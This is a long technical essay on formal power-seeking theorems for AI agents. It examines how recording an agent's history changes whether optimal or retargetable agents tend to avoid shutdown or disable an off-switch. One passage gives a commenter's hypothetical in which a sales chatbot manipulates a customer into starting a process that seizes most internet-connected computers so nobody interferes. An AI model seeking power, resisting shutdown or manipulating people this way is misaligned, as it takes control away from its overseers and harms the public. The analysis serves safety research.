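Suppose the agent has $k$ actions at every step and acts for $T$ steps. There are $k^T$ complete histories, and $k^{T-1}$ of them begin with any given first action. Take two first actions, $a$ and $a'$, and exchange the utility of each history that begins with $a$ with the utility of the history that begins with $a'$ and continues with the same actions. If $a$ was strictly better than $a'$ before the exchange, $a'$ is strictly better afterwards. The exchange undoes itself, so it pairs the members of an orbit that favour $a$ with those that favour $a'$, and in every orbit

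$$\left|\{u' : a\text{ strictly better than }a'\}\right|=\left|\{u' : a'\text{ strictly better than }a\}\right|$$

where $u'$ runs over the orbit. Turner presented this as a corollary of the orbit results and did not write it up as a formal theorem. The argument is complete as it stands and needs only the definitions.

In the off-switch example, each first action leads to four of the 16 two-step histories. Room B no longer has an advantage because the count now includes choices that make no physical difference, such as which action the agent tries after shutdown.

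If a utility function gives the 16 histories different values, its orbit has $16!$ members, about 21 trillion. Each of the four first actions begins the best history in exactly a quarter of them, so each is optimal with probability 1/4. Under average reward on the base states, these probabilities ranged from 1/7 for stopping to 4/7 for entering room B. POWER is also equal across first actions if the 16 histories are terminal states with independent uniform rewards. It is 4/5 after any first action, compared with the earlier values of 1/2 for shutdown and 2/3 for room A.

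Turner compares the typical optimal policy in this setting to random twitching. The comparison is fair, because any sequence of actions is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 to the resulting history and 0 to all others. But the tie is a result about all utility functions taken together. By the neutrality result, those that ignore the memory favour room B as often as they did before, but they are too rare to affect the total.

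### Stopping against everything else

Even when every pair of actions ties, most of the orbit can favor not stopping. Twelve of the 16 histories begin with an action other than "stop", so if all the utilities differ, not stopping is optimal for three quarters of the orbit. This 3 to 1 ratio comes from the number of available actions, not from what shutdown does to the agent. The same ratio holds against "comply" and against "disable" when each is compared with all its alternatives. Corollary 6.14 similarly compares one option with all the rest.

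Adding a second stop button raises the number of actions at every step to five. Ten of the 25 histories then begin with one of the two buttons, so stopping is optimal with probability 2/5. Under average reward on the base states, the extra button has no effect, and the probability of shutdown stays at 1/7. Grouping the original four actions by what happens to the switch gives a different ratio, because the switch ends up disabled in eight of the 16 histories, or with probability 1/2.

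### Histories of what the agent sees

Leaving the actions out of the record has a large effect. Turner illustrates this with an agent that watches a black-and-white image and must flip exactly one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does later can change the image. After any other first move, it can keep flipping pixels, including pixel 1, until the end.

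In a three-step episode with an image of four pixels, all off at the start, there are 64 action-observation histories. Each first move leads to 16 of them, so dying ties with every other first move. But dying first leads to only one observation history, because the image then stays frozen whatever the agent does. Flipping pixel 2 first still allows 16, because each sequence of flips produces a different sequence of images.

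Suppose a utility function on observation histories rates the frozen history strictly above all 16 of those. Swapping the frozen history's utility with that of any one of the 16 gives a member of the orbit that favours flipping pixel 2. The 16 possible swaps all produce different functions, even from different starting functions, because we can tell which swap to undo by checking which of these 17 histories is now rated highest. So for every member of the orbit that favours dying, at least 16 favour flipping pixel 2, and at least 16/17 of the orbit rates flipping pixel 2 at least as highly as dying.

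With $T$ steps, the 16 becomes $4^{T-1}$, or about $3.2\times10^{29}$ for Turner's horizon of 50 steps. In Turner's larger version, with an image of 100 by 100 pixels, it is $10^{196}$. The effect does not require the agent to die. Suppose some first move restricts the agent to flipping two of the four pixels from then on. In a three-step episode, four observation histories are possible after that move and 16 after an unrestricted one, and the unrestricted move ranks at least as high under at least 4/5 of every orbit.

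The tendency to stay alive is weaker when rewards depend on states rather than complete histories. Turner converts the example into an MDP by adding the time step and an "alive" or "dead" label to the state, and by making the final images terminal. Under average reward, only the final image matters. Turner counts 16 final images that a living agent can reach, one for each on-off pattern of four pixels, and concludes that at least 16/17 of the variants of any reward function favour staying alive.

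That count is too high. Each step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of lit pixels is even after an even number of steps and odd after an odd number. After 50 steps, the living agent can reach only the eight images with zero, two or four lit pixels, and the guaranteed share is 8/9. A three-step episode also ends in one of eight images, those with one or three lit pixels. An agent that flips pixel 2 first can reach only seven of these, because the eighth requires flipping each of the other three pixels and only two steps remain.

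| What receives a value | 3 steps: pixel 1 first | 3 steps: pixel 2 first | 50 steps: pixel 1 first | 50 steps: pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-observation histories | 16 | 16 | $3.2\times10^{29}$ | $3.2\times10^{29}$ |
| Observation histories | 1 | 16 | 1 | $3.2\times10^{29}$ |
| Final images | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The correction does not change Turner's ordering. There is no tendency to stay alive with utilities over action-observation histories, a moderate tendency with rewards on states, and one that can grow exponentially with episode length with utilities over observation histories. Turner infers that giving an agent a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function.

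The number of observation histories grows exponentially only if the agent keeps making choices whose effects it can see. The off-switch example has seven observation histories however long the episode lasts, because the agent settles down after at most two steps. Room B therefore beats shutdown by 4 to 1 at any horizon of two steps or more, as it does under average reward.

### A world that remembers every action

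If each observation includes the agent's last action, observation histories become action-observation histories, and the tendency disappears again. A sufficiently detailed world might record the agent's actions without this addition. In an online exchange with Turner, a commenter called ofer imagined a sales chatbot in an Earth-like world, where a state gives the position of every atom. The chatbot's only actions are strings of text that appear somewhere in that world. If different strings always leave different traces, no two sequences of strings lead to the same state. The states then form a regular tree, with the same number of branches from every state.

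If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state in an infinite regular tree has the same POWER, because the tree below each state has the same structure. In a finite tree with terminal states, the equality holds only between states at the same depth. The actions available at any state all lead to the same depth, so they still lead to states with equal POWER.

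According to ofer, this showed that POWER with independent rewards did not track power in the ordinary sense. Adding a log of an agent's actions, or a blog that nobody reads, should not remove the agent's reasons to take control. A chatbot whose reward is the customer's total payments might do best by writing a string that manipulates the customer into starting a process that takes over most internet-connected computers. That process would then manipulate most other people through what it shows them, so that nobody interferes.

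Turner replied that this was one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. The chatbot's world has the same structure as one in which the agent writes a string in slot 1, then another in slot 2, and so on. Nothing that happens in the world gives the agent more strings to choose from or takes any away, so there is no reason to expect most rewards over its states to favour strings that disempower people.

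A particular goal can give an agent a clear reason to take control even when every first action is optimal for equally many members of the goal's orbit. In the off-switch example, suppose a utility function assigns 1 to the eight histories that end in room B and 0 to the other eight. Only "disable" and "delegate" are optimal for this function. Its orbit has 12,870 members, and each of the four first actions, including "stop", is optimal for 12,375 of them.

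Turner showed that there is no tendency to seek power when every reward over the tree's states counts, and ofer's single example cannot refute that. But ofer did show that equal POWER in such a tree is no evidence that an agent with a particular goal would leave people in control. Turner agreed that the tendency returns if one counts only rewards copied from the version of the world without a log, and expected the goals people actually give agents to be structured enough for it to appear in practice.

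They also disagreed about what a realistic record looks like. ofer suggested that footage from a security camera could serve as the log. Turner objected that a destroyed robot can no longer influence the footage, whereas the log keeps recording choices after the agent is dead. ofer answered that a robot sealed in a box can't affect the rest of the world either, yet a log could still detect what it does inside.

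If recording stops when the agent is switched off, "stop" leads to one history in the off-switch example and each of the other actions leads to four. Of the 13 histories, stopping is therefore optimal with probability 1/13 and each alternative with probability 4/13. The agent then tends to avoid shutdown even more strongly than under average reward on the base states, but has no tendency to prefer disabling the switch to complying. This follows from the definitions, and it means that the tie between stopping and continuing depends on the agent's choices still being recorded after it is switched off.

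Splitting only the shutdown state into many states can reverse the count. Thorstad proposes replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In a small version, where stopping lets the agent settle in any of five such states, stopping is best under average reward with probability 5/11, against 4/11 for room B. If agents would then tend to enter Dreamland, the danger has an easy fix. One could object that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states alike, but Thorstad argues that, in that case, counting states was never a good guide to what agents do.

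Action histories split shutdown into several outcomes in a similar way, but they split the other branches equally, which produces a tie. The second reply also applies to them, because if an agent does not care which ineffective button it presses after shutdown, the four action histories there count as one outcome.

### When two branches can end the same way

The same issue arises in decision trees. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* starts from a fixed set of outcomes and allows several branches of a tree to end in the same outcome. The agent chooses among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) and has more power when it has a wider range to choose from. Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would do. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never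 makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. The agent breaks ties at random.

The simplest comparison Tarsney considers is inclusion, where one branch offers every lottery that another offers, plus others. Tarsney proves that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set (Proposition 1), and applies this result to survival. A dead agent has one lottery left, and a living agent could, with some idealisation, get the same lottery by doing nothing.

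The off-switch example shows this when shutdown takes the place of $a_1$, so that an agent that complies can still switch itself off a step later. If outcomes are final states, stopping is never strictly better than complying. If the agent prefers $a_2$ to shutdown, it complies, and if it prefers shutdown, the two actions tie. Ignoring cases where it values the two outcomes equally, the agent complies with probability 3/4.

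If outcomes are complete histories, the argument no longer works. Stopping at once and complying before stopping are then different outcomes, and an agent may strictly prefer to stop at once. Tarsney's argument that free information is always worth having fails for the same reason. It relies on the agent being able to look and then act as if it had not, but if the outcome includes the fact that it looked, the agent can't get its original outcome by ignoring the information.

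"Disable" and "delegate" tie for every utility function when outcomes are final states. With complete histories as outcomes, a utility function can rate one higher than the other, and the tie means only that equal numbers of utility functions favor each.

Tarsney also considers a looser comparison, corresponding to containing a copy, in which one set of lotteries is at least as powerful as another if relabelling the outcomes turns the second into part of the first. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the first set, but Proposition 3 shows that it need not be strictly more likely, even when the first set has extra lotteries. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping $o_1$ and $o_2$ turns the upper lottery into the first of the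 lower ones, so going down confers more power. But the extra lottery attracts only agents that prefer $o_2$ to $o_1$, and they would go down without it. Agents that prefer $o_1$ to $o_2$ still go up, and the two preferences are equally likely, so a random agent is equally likely to go up or down.

This even split depends on the branches sharing their outcomes. With complete histories, the three outcomes reached by going down would differ from the three reached by going up. It follows from the definitions that some agents that would otherwise have gone up would then go down for the extra lottery, making a random agent strictly more likely to go down. Recording the past can therefore create a tendency as well as remove one.

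### Options that power cannot rank

Turner's tie requires a deterministic environment. If every plan after one action spreads its probability evenly over three histories, and every plan after another spreads it evenly over two, no relabelling turns one set of plans into the other. The theorems may then imply nothing about which action the agent tends to take. Tarsney proves that in some cases no general conclusion is possible.

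The construction works with any number of outcomes from three up. Suppose that chance decides which of the seven terminal states in the off-switch example the agent reaches, and that the agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out one state, leaving the other six with probability 1/6 each. The boost lets it give one state probability 1/3, leaving the other six with 1/9 each. An agent that values six states at 1 and one at 0 gets expected utility 1 from the veto and 8/9 from the boost. An agent that values one state at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/6 from the veto and 1/3 from the boost.

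Permuting the states changes neither result. All seven members of the first utility function's orbit prefer the veto and all seven members of the second's prefer the boost, so neither option beats the other in the sense of $\geq_{\text{most}}$. Tarsney concludes from this kind of case, in Proposition 5, that no complete ranking of options by power, however one defines power, always predicts which option a random agent is at least as likely to choose. Predicting the choice requires some information about the agent's goals, such as whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

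Tarsney expects the problem to matter less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such a position is attractive under almost any utility function. But this exception requires fairly coarse outcomes. Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are fine-grained enough, and complete histories are an extreme case of fine-grained outcomes. At the start of the off-switch example, the agent has absolute power over the 16 histories because it can bring about any of them. Whatever it does first permanently rules out 12 of them, regardless of how much power it gains later.

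Tarsney leaves open what happens when agents have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, Tarsney suggests, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents might still choose more powerful positions on balance. Whether they do depends on how those preferences enter the utility function. If the utility of a history is a value for the final state plus a separate value for the first action, we can permute the two sets of values independently. Swapping room A with part of room B then still works if "comply" and "disable" also exchange their action values, and $b_3$ and $b_4$ still give room B an advantage, so the tendency to disable the switch survives. It does not survive under an arbitrary utility function over histories, because how much the agent likes ending up in $b_3$ can then depend on how it got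 there.

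## Whether environmental symmetries survive

The swap of rooms A and B acts on base states. Once the state includes memory, a relabelling must also treat the record consistently. This is harder to meet for a symmetry of the environment, which must preserve all of the dynamics, than for the relabellings in the power-seeking theorems, which require only that one set of options contain a copy of another.

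### Symmetries and copies

An automorphism is a relabelling of an MDP that preserves its dynamics. It consists of a one-to-one map $\phi$ from the states onto themselves and, for each state $s$, a one-to-one map $\alpha_s$ from the actions at $s$ to the actions at $\phi(s)$, such that

$$T(\phi(s),\alpha_s(a))(\phi(s'))=T(s,a)(s')$$

for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$. If an action leads from one state to another with some probability, the relabelled action leads between the relabelled states with the same probability. Mahajan and Tulabandhula (2017), in *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a grid five columns wide, which maps onto itself when column $x$ becomes column $6-x$ and the actions "east" and "west" trade places.

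The definition comes from Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms*, which also requires the relabelling to preserve rewards. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) considers only the dynamics. That version fits here because the power-seeking theorems hold the dynamics fixed and vary the reward.

In the off-switch example, 48 relabellings of the base states preserve the dynamics. They shuffle $a_1$ and $a_2$ within room A and $b_1$ to $b_4$ within room B. The swap that makes "disable" tend to beat "comply" is not one of them, because it exchanges the entrances of the two rooms and an agent can reach $b_3$ from B but not from A. The theorem does not require the swap to preserve the dynamics, since it requires only the copy.

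A full symmetry between two actions would rule out a tendency. If an automorphism fixes the current state and swaps actions $a$ and $a'$, the pairing that produced a tie over complete histories splits every orbit evenly between the two actions. Tendencies arise when one side contains a copy of the other plus something more.

Ravindran and Barto's broader notion, the MDP homomorphism, is a map onto a simpler MDP that may merge states but preserves transition probabilities and rewards. The map that drops the memory, sending $(s,u)$ to $s$, is a homomorphism from the product environment to the base environment whenever the reward does not depend on the memory. Ravindran and Barto had shown earlier that state-action pairs with the same image have the same optimal value, and the neutrality result is a special case of this.

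### When a symmetry extends to the product

Take an automorphism $(\phi,\alpha)$ of the base environment and a one-to-one map $\psi$ from the memory states onto themselves. Together they send the augmented state $(s,u)$ to $(\phi(s),\psi(u))$. This is an automorphism of the product exactly when

$$\psi\big(\delta(u,L(s,a,s'))\big)=\delta\big(\psi(u),\,L(\phi(s),\alpha_s(a),\phi(s'))\big)$$

for every memory state $u$ and every step from $s$ to $s'$ that action $a$ can produce. On the left, the automaton starts in $u$, reads the label of the original step and moves to a new memory state, which $\psi$ then relabels. On the right, the automaton starts in the relabelled memory state and reads the label of the relabelled step. The equation requires both routes to end in the same place. The base dynamics already match, so the product's transition probabilities match too.

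The condition is easy to satisfy in two cases. If the relabelled step always has the same label as the original, $\psi$ can leave every memory state unchanged. If the labels change, it is enough that they change by a fixed permutation $\sigma$ and that $\psi$ respects the automaton's transitions, so that $\delta(\psi(u),\sigma(\ell))=\psi(\delta(u,\ell))$ for every memory state $u$ and label $\ell$. Both cases follow directly from the definitions.

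Swapping "disable" and "delegate" while keeping every state fixed is an automorphism of the base environment, because both lead to B. This swap doesn't extend to the product with the violation flag. If the flag is off at the start, "disable" turns it on and "delegate" does not, so the equation would require $\psi(1)=\psi(0)$, and $\psi$ would no longer be one-to-one. The 48 relabellings of states do extend, because they can keep the step labelled "violation" fixed.

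The product also has a new symmetry, at least among the 15 augmented states the agent can reach. It exchanges "disable" with "delegate", $(B,0)$ with $(B,1)$, and each $(b_i,0)$ with $(b_i,1)$, and leaves everything else, including the dynamics, unchanged. No pair of maps $\phi$ and $\psi$ produces this relabelling, because it changes the flag in room B but not at the start. "Disable" and "delegate" therefore still tie if all permutations of rewards over augmented states count, so losing a base symmetry does not prove that two actions have become unequal.

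This new symmetry does not preserve the prohibition, because it turns a penalty for disabling the switch into a penalty for delegating the job. Researchers in model checking, who verify every possible run of a system against a formal specification, encountered the same problem in the 1990s. In *Symmetry and Model Checking*, Emerson and Sistla (1996) studied systems of many identical processes and merged states that differ only in which process is doing what. With $n$ processes that each have $l$ local states, this can reduce the number of states from the order of $l^n$ to the order of $n^l$. But a check on the merged model is reliable only if the permutations of the processes preserve the specification as well as the system.

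*Exploiting Symmetry In Linear Time Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Ajami, Haddad and Ilié, 1998) is the closest published precedent for the equation above. It studies the product of a system and an automaton that represents the specification. Two product states count as symmetric if a symmetry of the system maps one system state to the other and the two automaton states have the same present and future behaviour under the same permutation. The paper proves that merging symmetric states does not affect whether the specification holds. Its systems have no probabilities or rewards, so the theorem does not cover power-seeking directly.

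Ajami and colleagues also found that an automaton can have useful symmetries in some of its states even when it has none as a whole. In one of their examples, with three processes, no permutation except the identity preserves the whole automaton, yet two of its states match when processes 2 and 3 are swapped. The violation flag is a simple case of this. Once it is on, labels no longer affect the automaton, so any symmetry of the remaining environment survives regardless of the labels.

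### Two halls and a key

The rooms in the off-switch example are already unequal. To see how memory affects a symmetrical environment, suppose an agent in a lobby can go left or right into one of two mirrored halls. The left hall leads to terminal states $l_1$ and $l_2$, and the right hall to $r_1$ and $r_2$. On the way to any terminal state, the agent can choose to reach up to a shelf, which takes no extra time. The base states don't include what the agent is carrying, so reaching makes no difference to them, and swapping left and right is an automorphism of the base environment.

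Suppose only the right-hand shelf holds a key, and a one-bit automaton records whether the agent has taken it. The mirror symmetry no longer extends to the product, because reaching turns the bit on in the right hall and does nothing in the left. The agent can now end up in $r_1$ or $r_2$ with or without the key, so there are four outcomes on the right and two on the left. If each augmented outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution and the agent maximises average reward, going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

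If the designer removes the recorded pickup actions, the count becomes 2 to 2 and the mirror extends again, because none of the remaining steps has the "key" label. Making the two outcomes with the key worse than all the others also makes the count 2 to 2, as long as the permutations leave those penalties in place.

Placing a key in each hall also restores the balance if the memory is symmetric between the two keys. Suppose the automaton distinguishes "no key", "left key" and "right key". The mirror exchanges the labels for the two pickups, $\psi$ exchanges the matching memory states, and the count is 4 to 4. The relabelling has to move both the agent and the record. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses states with a similar structure, in which an agent has a position on a graph and the places on the graph have features. Two such states can be equivalent after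 a relabelling of the graph even though they are unrelated entries in an ordinary table of states.

The count depends on what the automaton records, not on which halls have a key. If both halls have a key but the automaton records only the right one, the count is again 4 to 2.

The starting memory state also matters. Suppose the automaton remembers only which key the agent took last, and starts in the state "left". The equation still holds, with $\psi$ exchanging "left" and "right". But taking the left key now leaves the memory unchanged, so the left hall has two outcomes and the right hall has four. The mirror sends the lobby with memory "left" to the lobby with memory "right", a different augmented state, so it compares going right from one starting point with going left from another. *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries* (2010) avoids this in model checking by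 requiring a symmetry to preserve the set of initial states as well as the transitions and labels. To compare two actions at one augmented state, $\psi$ must fix the current memory state.

| Keys and memory | Outcomes on the left | Outcomes on the right | Does the mirror extend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2 | 2 | yes, trivially |
| Key on the right, one bit | 2 | 4 | no |
| The same, pickups forbidden | 2 | 2 | yes |
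| Key in each hall, matching memory | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Key in each hall, last key only, starting at "left" | 2 | 4 | yes, but it moves the start |

A mirror that does not preserve the labels still relates two different products, turning the environment with a recorded key on the right into the one with a recorded key on the left. Some model-checking methods use such symmetries. *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking* (2004) distinguishes methods that use only automorphisms that preserve the specification's predicates from methods that use all automorphisms. Emerson and Sistla describe a method of the second kind, which annotates the merged model with "guides" that track how the processes have changed places. A relation between two environments is less useful for power-seeking, because the theorems compare actions within a single environment.

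### Containment in one direction

The key on the right breaks the mirror symmetry, but the options after going right still include a copy of the options after going left. Exchanging the two halls, $l_1$ with $r_1$ without the key and $l_2$ with $r_2$ without the key, gives every option on the left a counterpart on the right. The outcomes with the key have no counterparts on the left, which a symmetry would require but a copy does not.

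The main comparison in the off-switch example also holds, for the same reason. With the violation flag added, we can swap $(A,0)$ with $(B,1)$, $(a_1,0)$ with $(b_1,1)$, and $(a_2,0)$ with $(b_2,1)$. This puts a copy of the options after "comply" inside the options after "disable", with the same timing, so Proposition 6.9 applies to the product at every discount rate. A similar swap, using the states with the flag off, works for "delegate". These conclusions are applications of a published theorem and concern orbits that include every permutation of rewards over augmented states.

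Ravindran and Barto describe a related case in which a robot has to collect an object from each of five rooms and then reach the corridor. The state includes five bits that record which objects the robot has. They find no useful simplification of the whole problem, although fetching an object is much the same task in each room. They therefore use a "partial" homomorphism, whose conditions apply only inside the rooms. A copy is partial in a similar way, because it relates only what the agent can do after two particular actions.

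Memory can also reverse a containment. Suppose the automaton ignores how the switch came to be disabled but records the first action the agent takes after settling in $a_1$ or $a_2$. That action has no physical effect, but the agent has four to choose from in each state, so room A now has eight long-run outcomes and room B still has four. Under average reward, Theorem 6.13 then implies that "comply" is favoured over "disable". For a containment to survive, the memory must not split the smaller branch into more outcomes than the larger one has.

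### Timing

Counting outcomes is enough to establish the symmetry when the agent maximises average reward and every option ends in a single terminal state with certainty. Each option is then a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, so swapping outcomes can map any set of them into any other set that is at least as large. If the two sets overlap, the shared outcomes stay in place and each remaining outcome in the first set is swapped with a different unshared outcome in the second.

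With discounting, the relabelling has to match the whole path, including when the agent is in each state. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries they need to prove results for every discount rate "hard-to-satisfy". A record of the past can break such a symmetry even if the environment itself is symmetrical.

Suppose that reaching for the shelf takes a step of its own, during which the agent stays in the hall. In the base environment the halls are still mirror images, and in either one the agent can go on reaching forever. The key is on the right only, and the agent takes it the first time it reaches. Staying in the left hall forever gives the visit distribution

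$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{lobby}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{e}_{(\text{left},0)}$$

while staying in the right hall forever gives

$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{lobby}}+\gamma\,\mathbf{e}_{(\text{right},0)}+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbf{e}_{(\text{right},1)}$$

The agent cannot stay in the right hall without taking the key, so its time there is divided between two augmented states. Every option on the right has a vector with at least three nonzero entries, and relabelling cannot turn a vector with two nonzero entries into one with three. The options on the right therefore no longer include a copy of those on the left, and Proposition 6.9 does not apply.

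Under average reward, the early steps don't count. The agent has five long-run destinations on the right (staying in the hall with the key, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ with or without it) and three on the left, so the containment holds again. With independent uniform rewards, the right hall's POWER approaches 5/6 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the left hall's approaches 3/4. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so the right hall also has more POWER when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimality probability to future work.

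### Irregular randomness

Randomness can also make a containment fail under average reward. Turner and colleagues mention irregular randomness as an obstacle to applying Theorem 6.13, and memory can introduce it where the base environment is regular. Suppose the halls no longer have shelves. The agent chooses a terminal state, and a coin toss decides whether it gets there through a north or a south doorway. The base environment is still symmetrical. In the right hall, a key hangs in every north doorway, and the agent automatically takes the key as it passes.

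On the left, the agent can choose either of two certain outcomes. On the right, the agent can choose $r_1$ or $r_2$, but a coin toss determines whether it ends up with the key, so there are four possible outcomes. No permutation turns a certain outcome into an even chance of two outcomes, so neither side contains a copy of the other.

The larger number of outcomes no longer settles which way the agent tends to go. Consider an average-reward agent, and permute the rewards among the six outcomes only:

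- If one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0, going right is better in four of the six arrangements and going left in two.
- If three outcomes are worth 1 and the rest 0, going left is better in 12 of the 20 arrangements, going right in four, and the two tie in the other four.

Neither direction wins in every orbit. These counts follow from the definitions.

A looser notion of symmetry might still cover some cases, and Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of long-run destinations as future work. In model checking, Emerson and Trefler define near automorphisms, which need not preserve transitions from states that all the relevant symmetries leave unchanged. The resulting merged model can still match the original step for step. This match is enough to check many specifications, but it does not preserve the number of outcomes on each side, which the comparisons over orbits depend on.

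### Lost cycles and complete histories

The average-reward theorems depend on the agent being able to stay in some states or return to them, and memory can interfere with this. For example, the automaton that tracks odd and even steps splits shutdown into two states, and the agent alternates between them. Corollary 6.14 then no longer covers shutdown, because it concerns single states in which the agent can stay. Theorem 6.13 still covers it, because the automaton splits $b_1$ in the same way, and exchanging both versions of shutdown with both versions of $b_1$ restores the copy.

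A complete history that keeps growing causes a deeper problem. A history with $t$ steps can occur only at time $t$, so the agent's discounted time in it is at most $\gamma^t$. Turner and colleagues define long-run destinations by multiplying discounted time by $1-\gamma$ and letting $\gamma$ approach 1. For every history $h$ of length $t$,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi}_h(\gamma)\;\leq\;\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t=0$$

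where $\mathbf{f}^{\pi}_h(\gamma)$ is the discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in $h$. Every entry is zero for every policy, so there are no long-run destinations to compare. The agent may still have a well-defined average reward, but nobody can calculate it from the share of time spent in each state.

The remedy is to stop the record after a fixed number of steps and make each final history absorbing, so the agent stays in it forever. If the environment is deterministic, each policy then ends in one final history and the counting rule applies. All the final histories have the same length, so they take equally long to reach, and whole branches can match at every discount rate.

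The horizon has to be long enough to include the choices that matter. In the off-switch example, if the observation histories stop after one step instead of two, shutdown, room A and room B each have one history, and room B's advantage disappears.

Complete action-observation histories preserve every base symmetry that fixes the start state. The relabelling applies to each entry, so $(s_0,x_0,s_1,\dots)$ becomes $(\phi(s_0),\alpha_{s_0}(x_0),\phi(s_1),\dots)$. In the original two halls, where both have shelves but only the right has a key, the history also records that the agent reached for the empty shelf on the left, and the count is 4 to 4. A single bit can break a symmetry that the full history preserves, because the bit records an event on one side and ignores its mirror image on the other.

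A full record also creates many new symmetries. In the off-switch example, the two-step histories form a tree with five branching points and four branches at each, so $24^5$ (7,962,624) relabellings preserve its dynamics, compared with 48 in the base environment. Some of them swap everything that follows "comply" with everything that follows "disable". Each of these two branches therefore contains a copy of the other, which is why room B's advantage became a tie in Turner's result on complete histories.

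## Whether decisions remain retargetable

Copies and symmetries describe what an agent could do. To predict what it will do, the theorems so far assume that it picks the best available option, which real systems seldom do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function, is retargetable if permuting the parameter can redirect the procedure's choice from one set of outcomes to another.

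### Three requirements and a count

Let $Y$ and $X$ be sets of outcomes, let $\Theta$ be the set of parameters, and let $f(Y\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the agent's decision procedure picks an outcome in $Y$ when the parameter is $\theta$. A parameter favours $Y$ if $f(Y\mid\theta)>f(X\mid\theta)$, and favours $X$ if the inequality is reversed. The procedure is simply retargetable from $Y$ to $X$ if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours $Y$ into one that favours $X$. By the published Proposition 3.4, if the procedure is simply retargetable, then in every orbit at least as many parameters favour $X$ as favour $Y$. A procedure that always picks an outcome in $Y$, regardless of $\theta$, is not retargetable in this sense.

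Simple retargetability assumes that every permutation of a parameter in $\Theta$ is also in $\Theta$. Definition 3.5 drops that assumption and allows several permutations. A procedure is retargetable from $Y$ to $X$ in $n$ ways if, for every orbit, there are permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three requirements for every $\theta$ in the orbit that favours $Y$:

1. Each $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ favours $X$.
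2. Each $\phi_i\cdot\theta$ is in $\Theta$.
3. Different permutations never give the same result, so $\phi_i\cdot\theta\neq\phi_j\cdot\theta'$ whenever $i\neq j$ and $\theta'$ is also in the orbit and favours $Y$.

Theorem 3.6 says that at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit then favour $X$ as favour $Y$, counting only members in $\Theta$. Write $O_X$ and $O_Y$ for those two groups. The published proof is one line of counting:

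$$|O_X|\;\geq\;\Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\cdot O_Y\Big|\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_i\cdot O_Y|\;=\;n\,|O_Y|$$

The inequality holds because every permuted parameter favours $X$ and stays in $\Theta$. The union has the same size as the sum because the permuted groups don't overlap. Each group is as large as $O_Y$ because a permutation never sends two different parameters to the same one. So at least $n/(n+1)$ of the parameters in the orbit favour $X$ at least as much as $Y$.

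Without the ban on overlaps, two swaps would not guarantee a two-to-one majority for $X$. Turner and Tadepalli construct a procedure whose parameter has six arrangements, three favouring $Y$ and three favouring $X$. Each of two swaps turns every arrangement that favours $Y$ into one that favours $X$, but the two sets of results overlap.

In the off-switch example without memory, let $Y$ be shutdown and $X$ the other six terminal states, and suppose the agent maximises average reward. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping rewards with any other terminal state makes that state the best. Each of the six swaps gives the highest reward to a different state, so no two swaps ever produce the same reward function. In every orbit, for each reward function that favours shutdown, at least six favour avoiding it. This is a stronger guarantee than Corollary 6.14 gives.

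### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same majorities hold for many other ways of choosing. Their Proposition A.11 covers agents that minimise utility, satisfice by picking at random among outcomes above a threshold, or draw a few outcomes at random and take the best. It also covers Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose an outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. Theorem A.13 extends this to any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Both results require that $X$ contain $n$ copies of $Y$ that do not interfere with one another, and that the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged.

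These agents choose among outcomes rather than actions, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Choosing this way makes the agents sensitive to how finely the state divides outcomes. In the off-switch example, a satisficer for which only shutdown and $b_1$ are good enough shuts down with probability 1/2 when the state has no memory. Adding a violation flag splits $b_1$ into two outcomes, and the probability falls to 1/3. With two-step action histories, shutdown accounts for four satisfactory outcomes and $b_1$ for two, so the probability rises to 2/3.

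The rewards in all three cases ignore the memory, but the neutrality result for optimal agents does not extend to an agent that samples from a list of outcomes. This follows directly from the definitions. The results about majorities over orbits are published theorems. They apply at each level of detail, but the list of outcomes is different at each level.

### An inventory as a record

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The screen shows which items the player is carrying, so it records a little of the past, because the player must have picked up those items earlier.

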